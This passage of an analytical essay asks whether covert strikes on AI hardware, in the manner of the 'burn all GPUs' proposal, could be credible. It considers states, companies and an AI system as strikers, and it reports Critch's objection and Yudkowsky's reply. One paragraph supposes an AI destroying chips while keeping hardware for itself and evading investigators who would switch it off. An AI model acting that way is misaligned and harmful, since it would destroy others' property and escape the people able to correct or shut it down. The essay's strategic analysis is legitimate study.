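States are better able than other actors to strike repeatedly. Lindsay concludes in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons like Stuxnet are difficult to build and tend to slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. But strong states would be the first suspects, and their secrets leak. Participants in the Stuxnet operation were talking to reporters less than two years after its discovery, and the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked the American government's policy directive on cyber operations in 2013.

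Fewer people would have to keep the secret at a company, but a company has no armed forces, and its own government's police can search its offices. If investigators identified the company, foreign victims might hold that government responsible as well. The company most likely to attempt such a strike is perhaps an AI developer that believes its rivals are about to build something uncontrollable. It would have to destroy its own data centres as well as its rivals', or explain why its own survived.

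An AI system has no employees who might confess, but it needs hardware to run on, so it can't destroy all of it. Investigators who suspected an AI would look for surviving machines and switch them off. To keep destroying chips, the AI would also need people or robots working for it, and the money and equipment they used would leave traces. Its assurances would be the hardest to believe, since governments can at least study a rival state's history, including whether it kept earlier promises.

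### "Burn all GPUs" as a lasting process

In Yudkowsky's 2021 version of "burn all GPUs", self-replicating machines destroy the chips. If they stay active and destroy new GPUs as they appear, nobody has to issue a threat, and credibility is not a problem because no leader has to decide whether a second strike is worth the risk. If the machines never missed one, builders would quickly learn that new GPUs get destroyed. They could also trust the machines to leave them alone otherwise, as long as the machines really did affect nothing else. This is the only version in which a striker could remain hidden and still prevent the hardware from ever coming back.

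A process that kept AI hardware from coming back would depend on technology that nobody has. It would also need a definition of a GPU, and people would look for chips that fell outside it. Ordinary processors are much slower for training AI, so getting around the definition might take a long time, but people would have a strong incentive to try. If the makers of the process could switch it off, the victims would keep searching for them to force them to do so. If nobody could switch it off, retaliation would achieve nothing, but nobody could correct a mistake either.

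Critch objects that an AI developer that intends to shut down all the others by force gives them reason to fear it and race against it, even before any strike. He accepts that humanity might want the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI developers should plan to acquire that power for themselves. Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to develop such an ability together was obviously impossible.

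A developer could try to avoid Critch's objection by keeping its intention secret, but it would have to do so through years of preparation, and any new recruit could reveal the plan. If it did keep the secret, the world would learn from the first strike that somebody had such a plan, but not who. Governments would then have reason to fear every rival capable of carrying it out, and some might attack a suspect before the next strike.
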